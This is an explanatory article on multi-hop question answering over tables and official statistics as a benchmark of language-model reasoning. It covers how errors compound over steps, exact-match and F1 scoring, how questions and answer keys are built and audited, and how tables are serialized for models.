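# Multi-hop question answering over tables and statistics as a test of language-model reasoning

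## What a multi-hop question over tables asks of a model

Multi-hop question answering over tables is a way of testing language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The model gets a question in ordinary language and has to look up several figures, sometimes using one result to work out where to look next, and then calculate the answer, which no single table cell contains. Researchers collect such questions and their answers into benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models. Several recent benchmarks use official statistics, the figures that governments and international bodies publish about population, schooling, prices or public debt. They include question sets on the World Bank's country data, the tables of Statistics Netherlands (the Dutch statistical office) and many decades of US Treasury documents.

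A model can score well on such a test by reasoning, but also because it was given the right page, saw the figure in training, or answered in the format that the scoring program accepts. It can score badly for the opposite reasons. How much of a score reflects reasoning depends on what the task contains, and working that out requires a few definitions.

A table is a grid whose rows stand for one kind of thing, such as countries, and whose columns stand for another, such as years. Each cell holds a value. A lookup means reading one value, given its row and column. An aggregation is a calculation over several values, such as a sum, average, maximum or share. A hop is a step whose result a later step in the chain uses. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, uses the term similarly, with each hop producing an intermediate result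 that feeds into the next. The answer key is the set of answers that a benchmark's makers consider correct, and it can contain errors.

### One region, three countries

Take an invented region with three invented countries.

| Country | Secondary pupils |
|---|---|
| Arvia | 600,000 |
| Belmar | 300,000 |
| Corlan | 100,000 |

Which country in the region has the most secondary pupils, and what share of the region's total does it have? The answer is Arvia, with 60%.

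Anyone who can see this small table can answer the question in seconds, but a model often isn't given such a table. If it has only the question and some kind of access to data, it has to do four rather different tasks.

The model has to plan which steps to take and in what order. Computing the share takes the figures for all three countries, so a plan that stops after finding the largest country lacks most of the data for the second half of the question. The model also has to find the right series. A statistical database may hold separate series for primary pupils, secondary pupils, upper-secondary pupils only, and the secondary enrolment rate, which is a percentage of an age group. A model that picks the rate could easily put Corlan first, since a small country can enrol nearly all its teenagers. The model then has to read the right cell, for the right year and in the right unit. Finally,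 it has to calculate that 600,000 + 300,000 + 100,000 = 1,000,000 and that 600,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.6.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, similarly distinguish planning, which is deciding on the steps, from execution, which is carrying them out. In their account, each step consists of retrieving some information and then combining it with what the model already has. They argue that researchers have often mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. The same mistake is easy to make with tables. A model that answers "Arvia, 67%" scores zero whether its plan was faulty or it planned perfectly and missed Corlan's row. Whether to call careful execution "reasoning" is partly a choice of words, but interpreting a score requires making that choice.

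The set-up of a test determines which of the four jobs it measures. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 277 papers, distinguishes closed-domain tests, in which the model receives the table, from open-domain tests, in which it must first retrieve the table from a large pool. The survey also separates retrieval questions, which only require finding the right cells, from questions that need further inference. The Arvia question tests reading and arithmetic if the model is given the table, but the same question mostly tests search if the model must first find the table among ten thousand.

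### Chains and parallel lookups

The three lookups in the example are parallel, meaning that they do not depend on one another. Once the model has the list of countries, it can fetch the three figures in any order, or all at once, and combine them at the end.

If the question is changed slightly to "How many secondary teachers work in the country with the most secondary pupils?", the model cannot look up the number of teachers until it has identified the country as Arvia. This is a sequential chain, where each step needs the result of the one before. *HotpotQA* (2018), a benchmark of questions over Wikipedia text, uses the term "bridge entity" for the thing a reader must identify before the second hop is possible, which here is Arvia. It also has a separate class of comparison questions, which compare two named things.

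This difference affects how one builds a system. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) describes a program that sorts questions by this property. A comparison question already names everything it is about, so the program writes all the sub-questions at once. For any other question it writes them one at a time, because a sub-question about "the country with the most pupils" may retrieve nothing useful until the program fills in the country's name. *Chain-of-Query* (2025) applies a related idea to tables. It splits off sub-questions about separate regions of a table and leaves the dependent steps to another component, on the grounds that sequential splitting carries errors from one step to the next.

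Many questions mix the two shapes. A notation from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FinQA*, a set of questions about company reports, makes the mixture visible. They write each calculation as a short program in which #0 stands for the result of the first step, #1 for the result of the second, and so on. In that notation the share in the example is

add(600000, 300000), add(#0, 100000), divide(600000, #1)

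and wherever a # appears, a later step depends on an earlier one. One of their own questions concerns the change in the number of Garmin shares vested between 2005 and 2006. For each year the program divides a total value, which appears in the text, by a value per option, which appears in the table. The two divisions are parallel. The subtraction that follows needs both.

A sequential chain is riskier than a parallel one, even when the arithmetic is no harder, because an early error changes what the later steps are about. If a model wrongly picks Belmar, it then looks up Belmar's teachers and reports a figure that is correct for Belmar but doesn't answer the question. *THOR* (2026) calls such a chain locally coherent but globally wrong, and points out that a checker may accept it if it tests only whether the evidence supports each step. Misreading Corlan's figure in the parallel version does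 less damage, because it changes the total but not the other lookups.

### Why long chains fail

Even when every step is easy, a chain of many steps can be unreliable. Suppose each of k steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the answer is correct only if all of them succeed. Then

P(correct answer) = p^k.

A model that uses a database to answer the example question needs nine steps: search for the series, get its code, list the region's countries, look up three values (one step each), pick the largest, add them up, and divide. *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah, 2026) describes roughly the same steps for questions on World Bank data. If the model gets each step right 97% of the time, it answers the question correctly with probability 0.97^9, or about 76%.

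*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) writes the same law with the error rate ε = 1 − p and adds a bound, (1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN), where N is the number of steps. The chance of success therefore depends roughly on the expected number of errors, εN, which here is 9 × 0.03 = 0.27. Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to some level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). With 97% accuracy per step, success falls below even odds at about 23 steps, and with 99%, at about 69. A gain of two percentage points per step, which would look small on a test of single lookups, triples the number of steps the model can complete at even odds.

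A model that answers half of a set of nine-step questions correctly may be getting about 93% of the individual steps right, so its score is poor evidence that it can't do any particular step. A rise from 76% to 91% on the same questions may reflect only an increase in step accuracy from 97% to 99%.

The formula is only as good as its assumptions, though, and tables violate all of them to some degree.

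The formula p^k can be wrong when errors are not independent. Suppose a model gets a lookup wrong only when it has chosen the wrong series beforehand, and that this happens 3% of the time. Each lookup is right 97% of the time, but the three are right or wrong together, so the chance that all are right is also 97%, where the formula gives 91%. A shared cause of error makes a flawless chain more likely than p^k implies. Many people expect the reverse, because one error makes others more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports mistakes in 3.1% of the reasoning steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of those that followed a wrong one. Only the first rate affects the chance of a flawless chain, because a chain has already failed once it contains an error. The exact probability of a flawless chain is the product of k probabilities, each the chance that a step succeeds given that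 all earlier ones have. It reduces to p^k if those chances are all equal.

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether errors lead to more errors, using a task similar to adding up a column of a table. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words turn by turn and asked for the running sum. They planted wrong sums in the record of earlier turns to see how past mistakes affect later accuracy. Ordinary models, even very large ones, gave worse answers later on when more mistakes were planted. The effect disappeared in the models they tested that write out their reasoning before each answer. A correction for dependence between errors that fits one kind of model therefore may not fit another.

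The steps also differ in how likely they are to fail. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that the independent-error argument treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as equally risky, when most of the risk comes from a small share of decisive tokens. They have not measured their two error rates jointly on any single benchmark, and their model concerns tokens rather than steps in a plan, so applying it to tables is an analogy, though it seems a fair one. If choosing the series succeeds 90% of the time and each of the eight other steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole succeeds 89% of the time. Adding eleven more routine steps, as a region with more countries would require, lowers that only to 88%. Using the original nine steps' average accuracy of 98.8% for all twenty steps would have predicted 79%.

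Finally, some errors do not affect the answer, and others get corrected. A model that swaps the figures for Belmar and Corlan still answers "Arvia, 60%". A model that calculates all three shares and finds that they add up to 130% has good reason to check its work. How far models do this unprompted is unsettled. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) surveys the evidence and finds that correction without any outside signal does not reliably improve accuracy and can lower it, though some later papers report success under narrower conditions. An agent, meaning a language model that calls tools in a loop and sees what they return, gets an error message if it requests a code that does not exist, but not if it requests an existing code that is the wrong one.

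Repeated attempts have the same limit. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish slips, which differ from one attempt to the next, from gaps in knowledge, which recur every time. Taking the majority answer over several attempts removes many slips, but it won't help if the model takes "secondary pupils" to mean the enrolment rate, because the same mistake will recur in each attempt. So p^k is a rough guide to why accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on any particular model's accuracy.

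### What is special about official statistics

Much of the information needed to understand a statistical office's tables is stored outside them. Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026), in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, describe the tables of Statistics Netherlands. Each column holds either a measure, which is the quantity counted (enrolled pupils), or a dimension, which divides the measure into categories (school type, school size, period). The categories appear as codes. One row of their example contains A025301, A041907, 2022SJ00 and 98213, and a reader can learn only from the accompanying metadata that A041907 stands for institutions with 101 to 201 pupils.

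Definitions also vary between tables and over time. Lageweg and colleagues mention that "green energy" includes biomass in one table and excludes it in another, that a municipality can exist one year and belong to a larger neighbour the next, and that the Dutch consumer price index has calculated electricity prices differently since 2023. A model that compares two years across such a break can look up and subtract the figures correctly and still report a change that is partly due to the change of method. Careful statisticians account for such breaks. *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025) applies a documented rule at each change of definition and never assumes that the old and new definitions are equal.

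Published parts need not add up to the published total. In the same Colombian data, the sum of the official population figures for the departments, Bogotá and nine other capitals differs from the national total by 0.013–0.018% for 2022–2025. A discrepancy of that size in the invented region could put the published total at 1,000,180 and Arvia's share at 59.99%. The difference wouldn't matter to a reader, but a scoring program with 60 as the correct answer might mark 59.99 wrong.

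Units cause larger errors. The unit often appears only once in a table, in a header or a note, and the surrounding text may use a different one. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built from company reports, gives the example of a firm whose cloud revenue appears in a paragraph as $38.1 billion and whose total revenue appears in the table as 125,843, in millions. To get the cloud share, 30.28%, a model must first convert one figure to the unit of the other. In the Arvia question, missing the note "in thousands" for all three countries doesn't change the share, because the factor cancels out.

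Revisions and missing figures can also change the answer. Offices commonly publish a provisional figure and replace it later. If Arvia's 600,000 becomes 612,000, its share rises to 60.5%, and the answer from a model with access to the newer edition won't match an answer key based on the old one. If Corlan reported nothing that year, the available figures add up to 900,000 and Arvia's share of them is 66.7%. A benchmark could reasonably accept that answer or treat the question as unanswerable, and its makers have to choose. A single score combines reasoning, such as deciding whether two series are comparable, with knowledge closer to that of a publisher's house style, such as what 2022SJ00 means.

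### Exact match and F1

Exact match gives credit only if the model's answer equals the answer key after minor formatting differences are removed. *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of questions about text passages, defined a version that ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *BOS Summary* (2026) describes essentially the same procedure, with lower-casing and the removal of extra spaces. If the key is "Arvia", then "arvia." counts as correct and "The country is Arvia" does not.

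F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, P, the share of what the model returned that is right, with recall, R, the share of what the key contains that the model returned:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the question is which countries have more than 200,000 secondary pupils. The answer key contains Arvia and Belmar, but the model returns all three countries. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1, F1 is 0.8, and exact match is 0.

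Both measures were designed for words and can misjudge numbers. If punctuation is deleted, "60.0%" becomes "600", which fails against a correct answer of "60%" but matches "6.00%". F1 over words would give "Arvia 61%" half credit against "Arvia 60%", although the calculation is wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore set F1 to zero for a numerical answer unless the number multiplied by its scale (thousand, million, percent) exactly equals the correct answer. They also keep the minus sign, which the earlier scoring code dropped. Other researchers convert answers to a standard form before comparing them, so that "Jan 1" and "01-01" match. This is more lenient, but as Zhou and colleagues note, different systems use different conversions, which can make comparisons between their scores misleading.

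### From one table to whole archives

The modern task took shape with WikiTableQuestions, a set of 22,033 questions on 2,108 Wikipedia tables that Pasupat and Liang (2015) presented in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*. The only condition was that a person could answer each question from its table alone. One question about a table of Olympic Games is "How many more participants were there in 1900 than in the first year?" Answering it takes two lookups and a subtraction, 24 − 14 = 10 nations. In a sample of 200 questions, only 13.5% were simple lookups. Later benchmarks combined tables with text. Chen, Zha and colleagues (2020), in *HybridQA*, linked table cells to Wikipedia passages, and TAT-QA and FinQA added units and financial arithmetic with questions about company reports. The calculations stayed short. In the *FinQA* set of Chen and colleagues, 59% of the programs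 have a single step and about 8% have three or more, so compounding calculation errors can explain rather little of what goes wrong there.

In all of these, the model received the table, or at least the page, along with the question. In the newest benchmarks, it has to find the table itself. Lageweg and colleagues test two languages, with more than a thousand candidate tables for every question in each. *LakeQA* (2026) uses a data lake (a large store of mixed data) at the scale of millions, and OfficeQA draws on the Treasury documents. Agents with search tools made such tests practical. The arithmetic can be as simple as Arvia's 60%, but the question may give no hint of which of several near-identical tables its author had in mind.

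## How the questions and answer keys are made

How benchmark makers produce the questions and answer key affects what a score means. It influences which steps a question really requires, how natural the question sounds and how often the key is wrong. Benchmark makers can pay people to read tables and documents and write questions about them. They can also use templates, which are patterns with slots such as [country] and [year] that a program fills from a database. Or a program can generate a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases, and run it to get the answer. A language model then turns the query into an ordinary question.

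| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People writing | Tables, documents, paid writers | Varied questions, answers recorded by hand | Wrong or incomplete answers, ambiguity, questions that need fewer steps than intended |
| Templates | Patterns with slots, a database | Many questions of known structure | Wording that echoes column names, questions nobody would ask |
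| Generated queries | A database, a language model | Many questions, answers from running the query | Long-winded wording, wording that doesn't match the query |

The methods overlap. The questions on World Bank data come from templates, people wrote and verified OfficeQA's questions about Treasury documents, and experts checked the questions on Statistics Netherlands tables.

### People writing from documents

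For HybridQA, published in 2020, Chen and colleagues collected 13,000 Wikipedia tables with 5 to 20 rows each. For every link in a table, they added up to twelve sentences from the introduction of the linked article. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, received one table with its passages and had to write six questions that required both the table and the passages. The job took about 12 minutes and paid $2.30. Five graduate students in computer science accepted or rejected the results, and 69,611 questions remained after some automatic filtering.

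The workers had habits that could have made the test easier than it looked. They tended to ask about the top rows of a table, so the team highlighted other regions for them to use. They also favored the first few sentences of a passage, so the team rejected batches in which all the answers came from there. The hardest problem was questions that only seem to need two sources, which also occur in multi-hop questions over plain text. For example, one table lists the athletes who carried Burma's flag at successive Olympics. A question about the birth date of the runner who carried it in 2012 can be answered without the table, because only one of the flag bearers was a runner and the word "runner" is enough to find his article. Reviewers rejected such questions when they noticed them.

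Chen and colleagues sorted the questions by the route from question to answer:

| Route | Share |
|---|---|
| Passage, then table, then another passage | 35.1% |
| Table, then passage | 23.4% |
| Passage, then table | 20.3% |
| Table and passage together identify a cell | 17.3% |
| Two parallel chains and a comparison | 3.1% |
| Several chains and a superlative, such as "earliest" | 0.8% |

Almost all HybridQA questions require only looking things up. About 1% of the answers require a count, a sum or an average, so a HybridQA score barely measures aggregation.

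To test whether the questions need both sources, the team built one model that saw only the table and another that saw only the passages. On the test set, the table-only model reached 8.3% exact match and the passage-only model 19.1%. HYBRIDER, their model that combines the two sources, reached 43.8%, and people reached 88.2% on a sample of 500 questions. Together, the two single-source models answered at most 27.4% of the test questions correctly, so HYBRIDER was the only one of the three models to answer correctly on at least 16.4% of the test set.

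That is good evidence that combining the sources helps, but weaker evidence that the questions require it, because a low score can also come from a weak model. The passage-only model read a few hundred words from five retrieved passages, and the table-only model could write only very simple queries. Reading the questions is a more direct check. *SPARTA* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) inspected 100 of the questions and found 11 in which the table and the passage contained the same fact, so either source was enough.

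### What happens when the table is no longer supplied

HybridQA's workers wrote with a table in front of them, and many of their questions make little sense without it. A question about "the players" in a table of Dutch players, for example, is too vague to use as a search query. In *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2020) reworked the questions into OTT-QA, in which a system has to search more than 400,000 tables and 5 million passages. Workers first added the fewest words that would make each question stand on its own. The results were often contorted, so the team sent the worst quarter back for rewriting. The team also collected 2,200 new questions on 1,100 new tables, mainly for testing, so that a system couldn't benefit from quirks of the old tables.

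The larger collection also changed how many steps the questions need. In a sample of 100, Chen and colleagues found that 13 needed only one table or passage, 57 needed one of each, and 30 needed a table and two passages. Because Wikipedia often gives the same information in several places, some questions could be answered in other ways, 9% from a single passage, 18% from two passages and 4% from two tables. A question written from one table and its linked passages may therefore be answerable without the table when all of Wikipedia is available.

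A low score with only one source can badly overstate how many questions need two. The best OTT-QA system scored 27.2% exact match on the test set, but only 8.8% when it could retrieve just text and 4.4% when it could retrieve just tables. The researchers concluded that both sources are necessary. By their own count, though, text alone suffices for roughly 27% of the questions, about three times as many as the text-only system answered. HYBRIDER's score on OTT-QA also depended heavily on the search. It scored 43.0% when it received the correct table and links, but at most 9.7% when a keyword search had to find them.

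### Templates and linked tables

Databases usually spread information over several tables and connect them with keys. A primary key is a column, or combination of columns, that uniquely identifies each row, such as an employee number in a list of employees. A foreign key is a column that refers to rows in another table, such as the same employee number in a list of salary payments. A hop is a step from one table to another using a foreign key.

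In *MMQA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around such links. They started from Spider, an existing collection of more than 200 databases for testing text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. They filled 45 handwritten query templates from these databases, and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo turned the resulting queries into questions. Two human experts then marked the tables' keys and worked out the answers, and a third settled disagreements. The benchmark has 2,591 questions over two tables and 721 over three, and the tables average well over a thousand rows.

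One question is when the government founded the departments whose secretary was born in Alabama. The table of heads has a row for Tiger Woods, born in Alabama, with head ID 1. That table doesn't list his department, but the management table pairs head ID 1 with department ID 7. In the department table, ID 7 is Commerce, founded in 1903, so the answer is 1903. Head ID and department ID are the primary keys of the head and department tables, and both are foreign keys in the management table. Some of the data are invented (the golfer was born in California), so a model that relied on memory would fail at the first lookup.

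Wu and colleagues set five tasks: retrieving the right tables, writing the SQL query, answering the question, selecting the primary keys, and selecting the foreign keys. The best of the seven models they compared was o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The table gives its results, in percent, when it was given one worked example.

| Task | o1-preview, two tables | People, two tables | o1-preview, three tables | People, three tables |
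|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering (exact match) | 50.8 | 89.8 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Selecting primary keys | 49.5 | 96.5 | 46.8 | 98.7 |
| Selecting foreign keys | 34.2 | 95.3 | 40.8 | 97.5 |

GPT-4 answered 28.9% of the two-table questions, and the small open models answered between 5% and 11%. The researchers scored SQL by how many words a model's query shares with the reference query, which is a poor measure because two differently written queries can return the same result. Plain keyword search did very badly at retrieval. The researchers' own retrieval method splits the question into sub-questions and favours tables that share a column with those already found. It raised F1 from 57.4 to 68.3 on the two-table questions when the system could return two tables.

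Reasoning accounts for only part of the large gap between o1-preview and people. Exact match rejected "ten" where the answer key had "10". In a sample of 100 answers from o1-preview, exact match accepted about 46 and human checkers accepted 59, so roughly a quarter of the apparent errors were differences of form. The human score also seems to come from the experts who wrote the answer key, which makes it closer to a measure of their agreement with one another than to an independent test. o1-preview answered half the questions correctly but identified only a third of the foreign keys, probably because the key tasks ask for every key in the tables, whereas a question uses one or two.

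Template questions can also reveal which columns to use. One asks about departments whose heads have a "temporary acting value" of "Yes", which is nearly the column's name. Wu and colleagues had 100 questions reworded into more natural English, and o1-preview's exact-match score fell from 43.5% to 40.7% on questions over two tables and from 39.8% to 34.4% on questions over three. Each group had 50 questions, so these drops amount to only one to three questions, but the two other models tested also scored lower on both groups.

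### Generating the query first

Templates limit a benchmark to the patterns their designers thought of. Park and colleagues instead had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write the SQL queries for SPARTA, which covers basketball, films and medical records. Its code repository lists 1,130 questions for each subject.

They began with a database that held all the facts, including those the tested model would see only as text. For basketball, they used published game reports whose contents other researchers had already put into tables, along with six public datasets on topics such as salaries and awards. A statement in a report, such as how many points a player scored, became a row that SQL can query. For films and medicine, they did the reverse, setting aside some ordinary tables and using handwritten rules to turn their rows into sentences. The "text" in these two areas is therefore far more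 regular than real prose.

The model then writes queries that contain other queries. The question about teachers in the country with the most pupils, from the invented region of Arvia, Belmar and Corlan, would look like this:

SELECT teachers FROM staff WHERE country = (SELECT country FROM enrolment ORDER BY pupils DESC LIMIT 1)

The inner query returns Arvia, and the outer query uses that result to find the number of teachers. Park and colleagues count each nesting as one hop. Queries nested inside one another form a chain, and queries placed side by side within the same outer query form branches, so a question has both depth and breadth.

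The program builds each query from the inside out and runs every part before wrapping another around it. The researchers argue that human analysts work in this order, and they use it to keep the queries' structure natural. It also lets the program detect failures early. If an addition leaves the query with no results, the program removes conditions, latest first, until rows appear again. It picks one of those rows and traces which condition excludes it, a technique that database researchers call why-not provenance. The model then rewrites only that condition, for instance by lowering a salary threshold from 800,000 to 600,000. Producing 600 nested queries this way took 4,722 calls to the model, compared with 8,253 without the tracing and 13,962 when the model added all the nested conditions at once.

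The repair step set the salary threshold at 600,000 so that the query would return a result, not because anyone wanted to know about that figure. Every surviving query has a result, so no question in SPARTA has "none" as its answer. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a model would make up an answer when the data contain none.

A second language-model system converts each query into a question, and three computer science students compare the two and correct the wording. Checking 3,300 questions took them 1,493 minutes, or 27 seconds per question, while HybridQA's workers needed about two minutes to write one. Three other students rated how natural the queries were on a scale from 1 to 5. SPARTA's nested queries scored 118% higher than queries from randomly filled templates, so the template queries scored at most 2.3. One template query that Park and colleagues mention runs without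 error but matches every player, because it looks for players not born in Chicago or not born in Dallas.

### Errors in the answer keys

Park and colleagues also audited older datasets, taking 100 questions from each. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report. MultiHiertt is a benchmark of questions about financial reports that contain several tables.

| Dataset | One source would suffice | Answer incomplete | Answer wrong, or question unanswerable | Total |
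|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridQA | 11 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| MultiHiertt | 4 | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| TAT-QA | 29 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| FinQA | 7 | 0 | 10 | 17 |

(Elsewhere in their paper the FinQA total is 27, but only 17 fits the breakdown.) The totals combine two different faults. If the table and the text contain the same fact, the question tests less than it is meant to, but a correct model still gets the point. If the key is wrong or incomplete, a correct model loses the point. TAT-QA has the most faulty questions of the four, with 30, but only one of them has a key that would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. MultiHiertt has 22 questions with such keys, so even a perfect model might score below 80% there.

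An answer key generated by a query can still be wrong if a person wrote the query incorrectly. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked two well-known text-to-SQL benchmarks, using an AI agent to flag suspicious cases and human SQL experts to make the final decisions. They found faults in 52.8% of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow. One BIRD question asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The reference query runs and returns a school, but it sorts by enrolment from kindergarten to grade 12. It therefore uses the wrong series, a mistake that such a test should catch in a model.

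The percentages include ambiguous questions, so they overstate how many keys are plainly wrong, but the flaws still affected scores considerably. When Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 systems on it, CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and other systems moved by up to nine places. The ranking on the uncorrected sample correlated strongly with the ranking on the full uncorrected set (0.85) but weakly with the ranking on the corrected sample (0.32). Some of the differences between systems on the BIRD leaderboard therefore reflect how well each one reproduces the annotators' mistakes.

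Park and colleagues report no errors in a sample of 100 SPARTA questions. This is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, since at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The answer to a generated query is correct for that query by construction, so the remaining risk is that the question's wording does not match the query. One of the twenty examples they print asks which Western Conference teams faced the Celtics more than once in the Finals, but its query counts only the Finals that the Celtics won. A team that met the Celtics twice and beat them once would be missing from the answer key, and a model that correctly included it would lose points.

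### Why scores fall on SPARTA

Park and colleagues tested two systems that do well on HybridQA, both running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. ODYSSEY links table cells and documents into a graph that the model explores. HProPro has the model write a program that works on the tables. When the right tables and passages were supplied, ODYSSEY's F1 fell from 69.5 on HybridQA to 35.6 on SPARTA, and HProPro's fell from 70.5 to 40.4. When systems had to search for the evidence themselves, the best one on SPARTA scored 22.6, compared with 56.0 on OTT-QA.

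The researchers take this as a sign of fundamental weaknesses in reasoning across tables and text. But SPARTA differs from the older benchmarks in several ways, and their breakdowns suggest that depth explains less of the drop than one might expect.

Going from one level of nesting to three cut the F1 of both systems by about half, but 45.5% of SPARTA's questions contain no nesting and only 9.1% are three levels deep. HProPro apparently averaged 34.5 on nested questions. If that figure covers all three subject areas, it must have averaged about 47.5 on the questions without nesting (0.455 × 47.5 + 0.545 × 34.5 ≈ 40.4). That is still 23 points below its score on HybridQA, where most questions take two or three hops. On this estimate, nesting explains about 7 of the 30 points between HProPro's HybridQA and SPARTA scores.

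New operations account for a few more points of the loss. Half of SPARTA's questions involve an aggregation, compared with about 1% in HybridQA. HProPro scored 37.2 on these questions and ODYSSEY 28.4; without them, the two systems' averages would be about 3 and 7 points higher, respectively. HProPro scored even lower, 21.4, on questions that require sorting and taking the top few results, but these make up fewer than 8% of the total. Many nested queries also contain an average or a maximum, so adding these effects to those of nesting would count some of the loss twice.

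Much of the rest probably comes from the data. All three subject areas have the same planned mix of question shapes, yet ODYSSEY scored 54.2 on the medical questions, whose tables have 200 rows or fewer, and 24.2 on films, where the average table has about 10,000. That 30-point difference is nearly as large as the drop the benchmark is known for. HProPro did better on films (47.1) than on medicine (41.0), presumably because a program can loop over 10,000 rows as easily as 200. It had more trouble with text, scoring 45.2 on questions that needed only tables and 16.3 on those that needed both, although it did well on HybridQA, where every question is supposed to need both. The designers of the two systems built them for one table with linked documents, and Park and colleagues made only minimal changes so that they could handle several tables.

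Familiarity with a benchmark also matters in the search setting. A reader model whose developers had trained it on OTT-QA beat HProPro by 9.2 points on that benchmark but lost to it by 11.0 points on SPARTA. The answers also differ in form. HybridQA requires one short piece of text, while SPARTA often requires a complete list, and every missing item lowers recall.

The fall of more than 30 points is real, but it mostly can't be read as a measure of how badly models handle long chains. Nobody has yet varied the factors one at a time. Asking simple lookup questions over SPARTA's tables, first at full size and then cut to fifteen rows, would show with fairly little effort how much of the fall has nothing to do with multi-hop reasoning.

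### Why the number of hops says little about difficulty

Benchmarks often advertise their number of hops, but they count different things. OTT-QA counts the tables and passages that one has to read. SPARTA counts nested queries, but not always consistently. An early project page for *SPARTA* labels a question "4-Hop" although its query contains three nested queries. Another question asks which point guards drafted between 2000 and 2005 had a certain kind of game. POSTECH, the Korean university behind the benchmark, breaks it into three steps on the official site, although it has one hop by the paper's rule.

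Even with a fixed definition of a hop, the same number of hops can describe very different tasks. HProPro's F1 was 25% lower with three nested queries side by side than with a single one, and 47% lower with three inside one another. In MMQA, adding a third table lowered o1-preview's score by 2.5 points and GPT-3.5's by about 2, while people did slightly better with three tables than with two. GPT-4's results can't be used for this comparison because its three-table figures equal Gemini-pro's two-table figures in six of seven columns, probably due to a copying error. Table length mattered more. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy declined gently up to about 800 rows and then dropped sharply.

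The steps within a chain also differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues measured how often each stage of HYBRIDER succeeded. Finding candidate cells worked 87.4% of the time, ranking them 87.9%, and moving to the correct neighbouring cell, which they call the hop, 89.2%. Extracting the answer from the text worked only 61.9% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about 42%, close to the model's overall accuracy. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the loss comes from the final extraction step, which involves no hopping.

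How hard a step is also depends on the tools available. One SPARTA question is how many films have a median rating above 5 and an average rating above 5.5. It has no nested query, so its hop count is zero, and the answer is 4,877. A one-line program gets this right immediately, but a model that has to read the table would need to check 7,872 rows without a mistake.

### Checkable or natural

Generated questions are easy to produce in large numbers, and anyone can rerun the query to check the answer. Their makers also know which operations each question contains, which made it possible to break down SPARTA's results by operation. But they use wording that few people would. One 71-word basketball question asks for teams that outscored the Thunder's best result under one condition and the best result of certain other teams under two more. It also excludes the Pistons and requires an arena capacity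 above 20,000, but the arena could belong to the teams it asks for or to the teams they are compared with. The SQL is unambiguous, but the tested model isn't given it.

People write shorter and more varied questions, though this took four times the labour for HybridQA. They also leave out details that seem obvious while they are looking at the table. This can make questions ambiguous, which is one of four recurring faults that Jin and colleagues looked for in human-written benchmarks. The other three are queries based on a misunderstanding of the question, the database or the subject matter.

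A sensible compromise is to generate the query and have people rewrite the question. Park and colleagues tried this on 100 questions, and HProPro's F1 hardly changed, from 45.2 to 45.0. In MMQA, rewriting lowered the models' scores by a few points, probably because the original wording had given away the right columns. Rewriting brings back some of the labour, and someone has to check that the new question still matches the query.

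## Reading a supplied table and calculating from it

When the prompt (the text a model receives) already contains the right table, the score measures reading and calculating, not search. SPARTA's results suggested that the size and form of the data matter at least as much as the number of hops. Tests with supplied tables can check this more directly, because researchers can change a table's length, layout or contents and ask the same kind of question again.

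### Turning a grid into text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, so a program first has to convert the table to a string, which researchers call serialization. The program usually writes the table row by row and marks where each cell ends. CSV separates cells with commas, and Markdown separates them with vertical bars. JSON repeats the column names in every row, and HTML puts tags around each cell.

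The small table of Arvia, Belmar and Corlan survives any of these formats. But suppose the statistical office splits pupils and teachers into lower and upper secondary, under two headings that each span two columns. In CSV, the table might begin like this:

```
,Secondary pupils,,Secondary teachers,
Country,Lower,Upper,Lower,Upper
Arvia,350000,250000,20000,18000
```

Each wide heading now sits over one column instead of two, and "Upper" occurs twice. A model has to count the commas to work out that 18,000 is a number of teachers. HTML avoids this problem because a tag can record that a heading covers two columns. Merged cells in the rows below cause similar trouble. If the region's name appears once beside three countries, the second and third rows begin with an empty cell, and the string doesn't show whether that means "same as above" or "missing".

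Writing a table row by row also separates the values in each column. In a table with c columns, a cell's right-hand neighbour comes next in the string, but the cell below it comes c places later. *RUST-BENCH* (Abhyankar, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2025) uses tables of US research grants with 28 columns, some of which contain whole paragraphs. These tables average about 32,000 tokens over 45 rows, so values in the same column of consecutive rows are about 700 tokens apart. To add up a column, a model has to find one number about every 700 tokens without taking any from another column.

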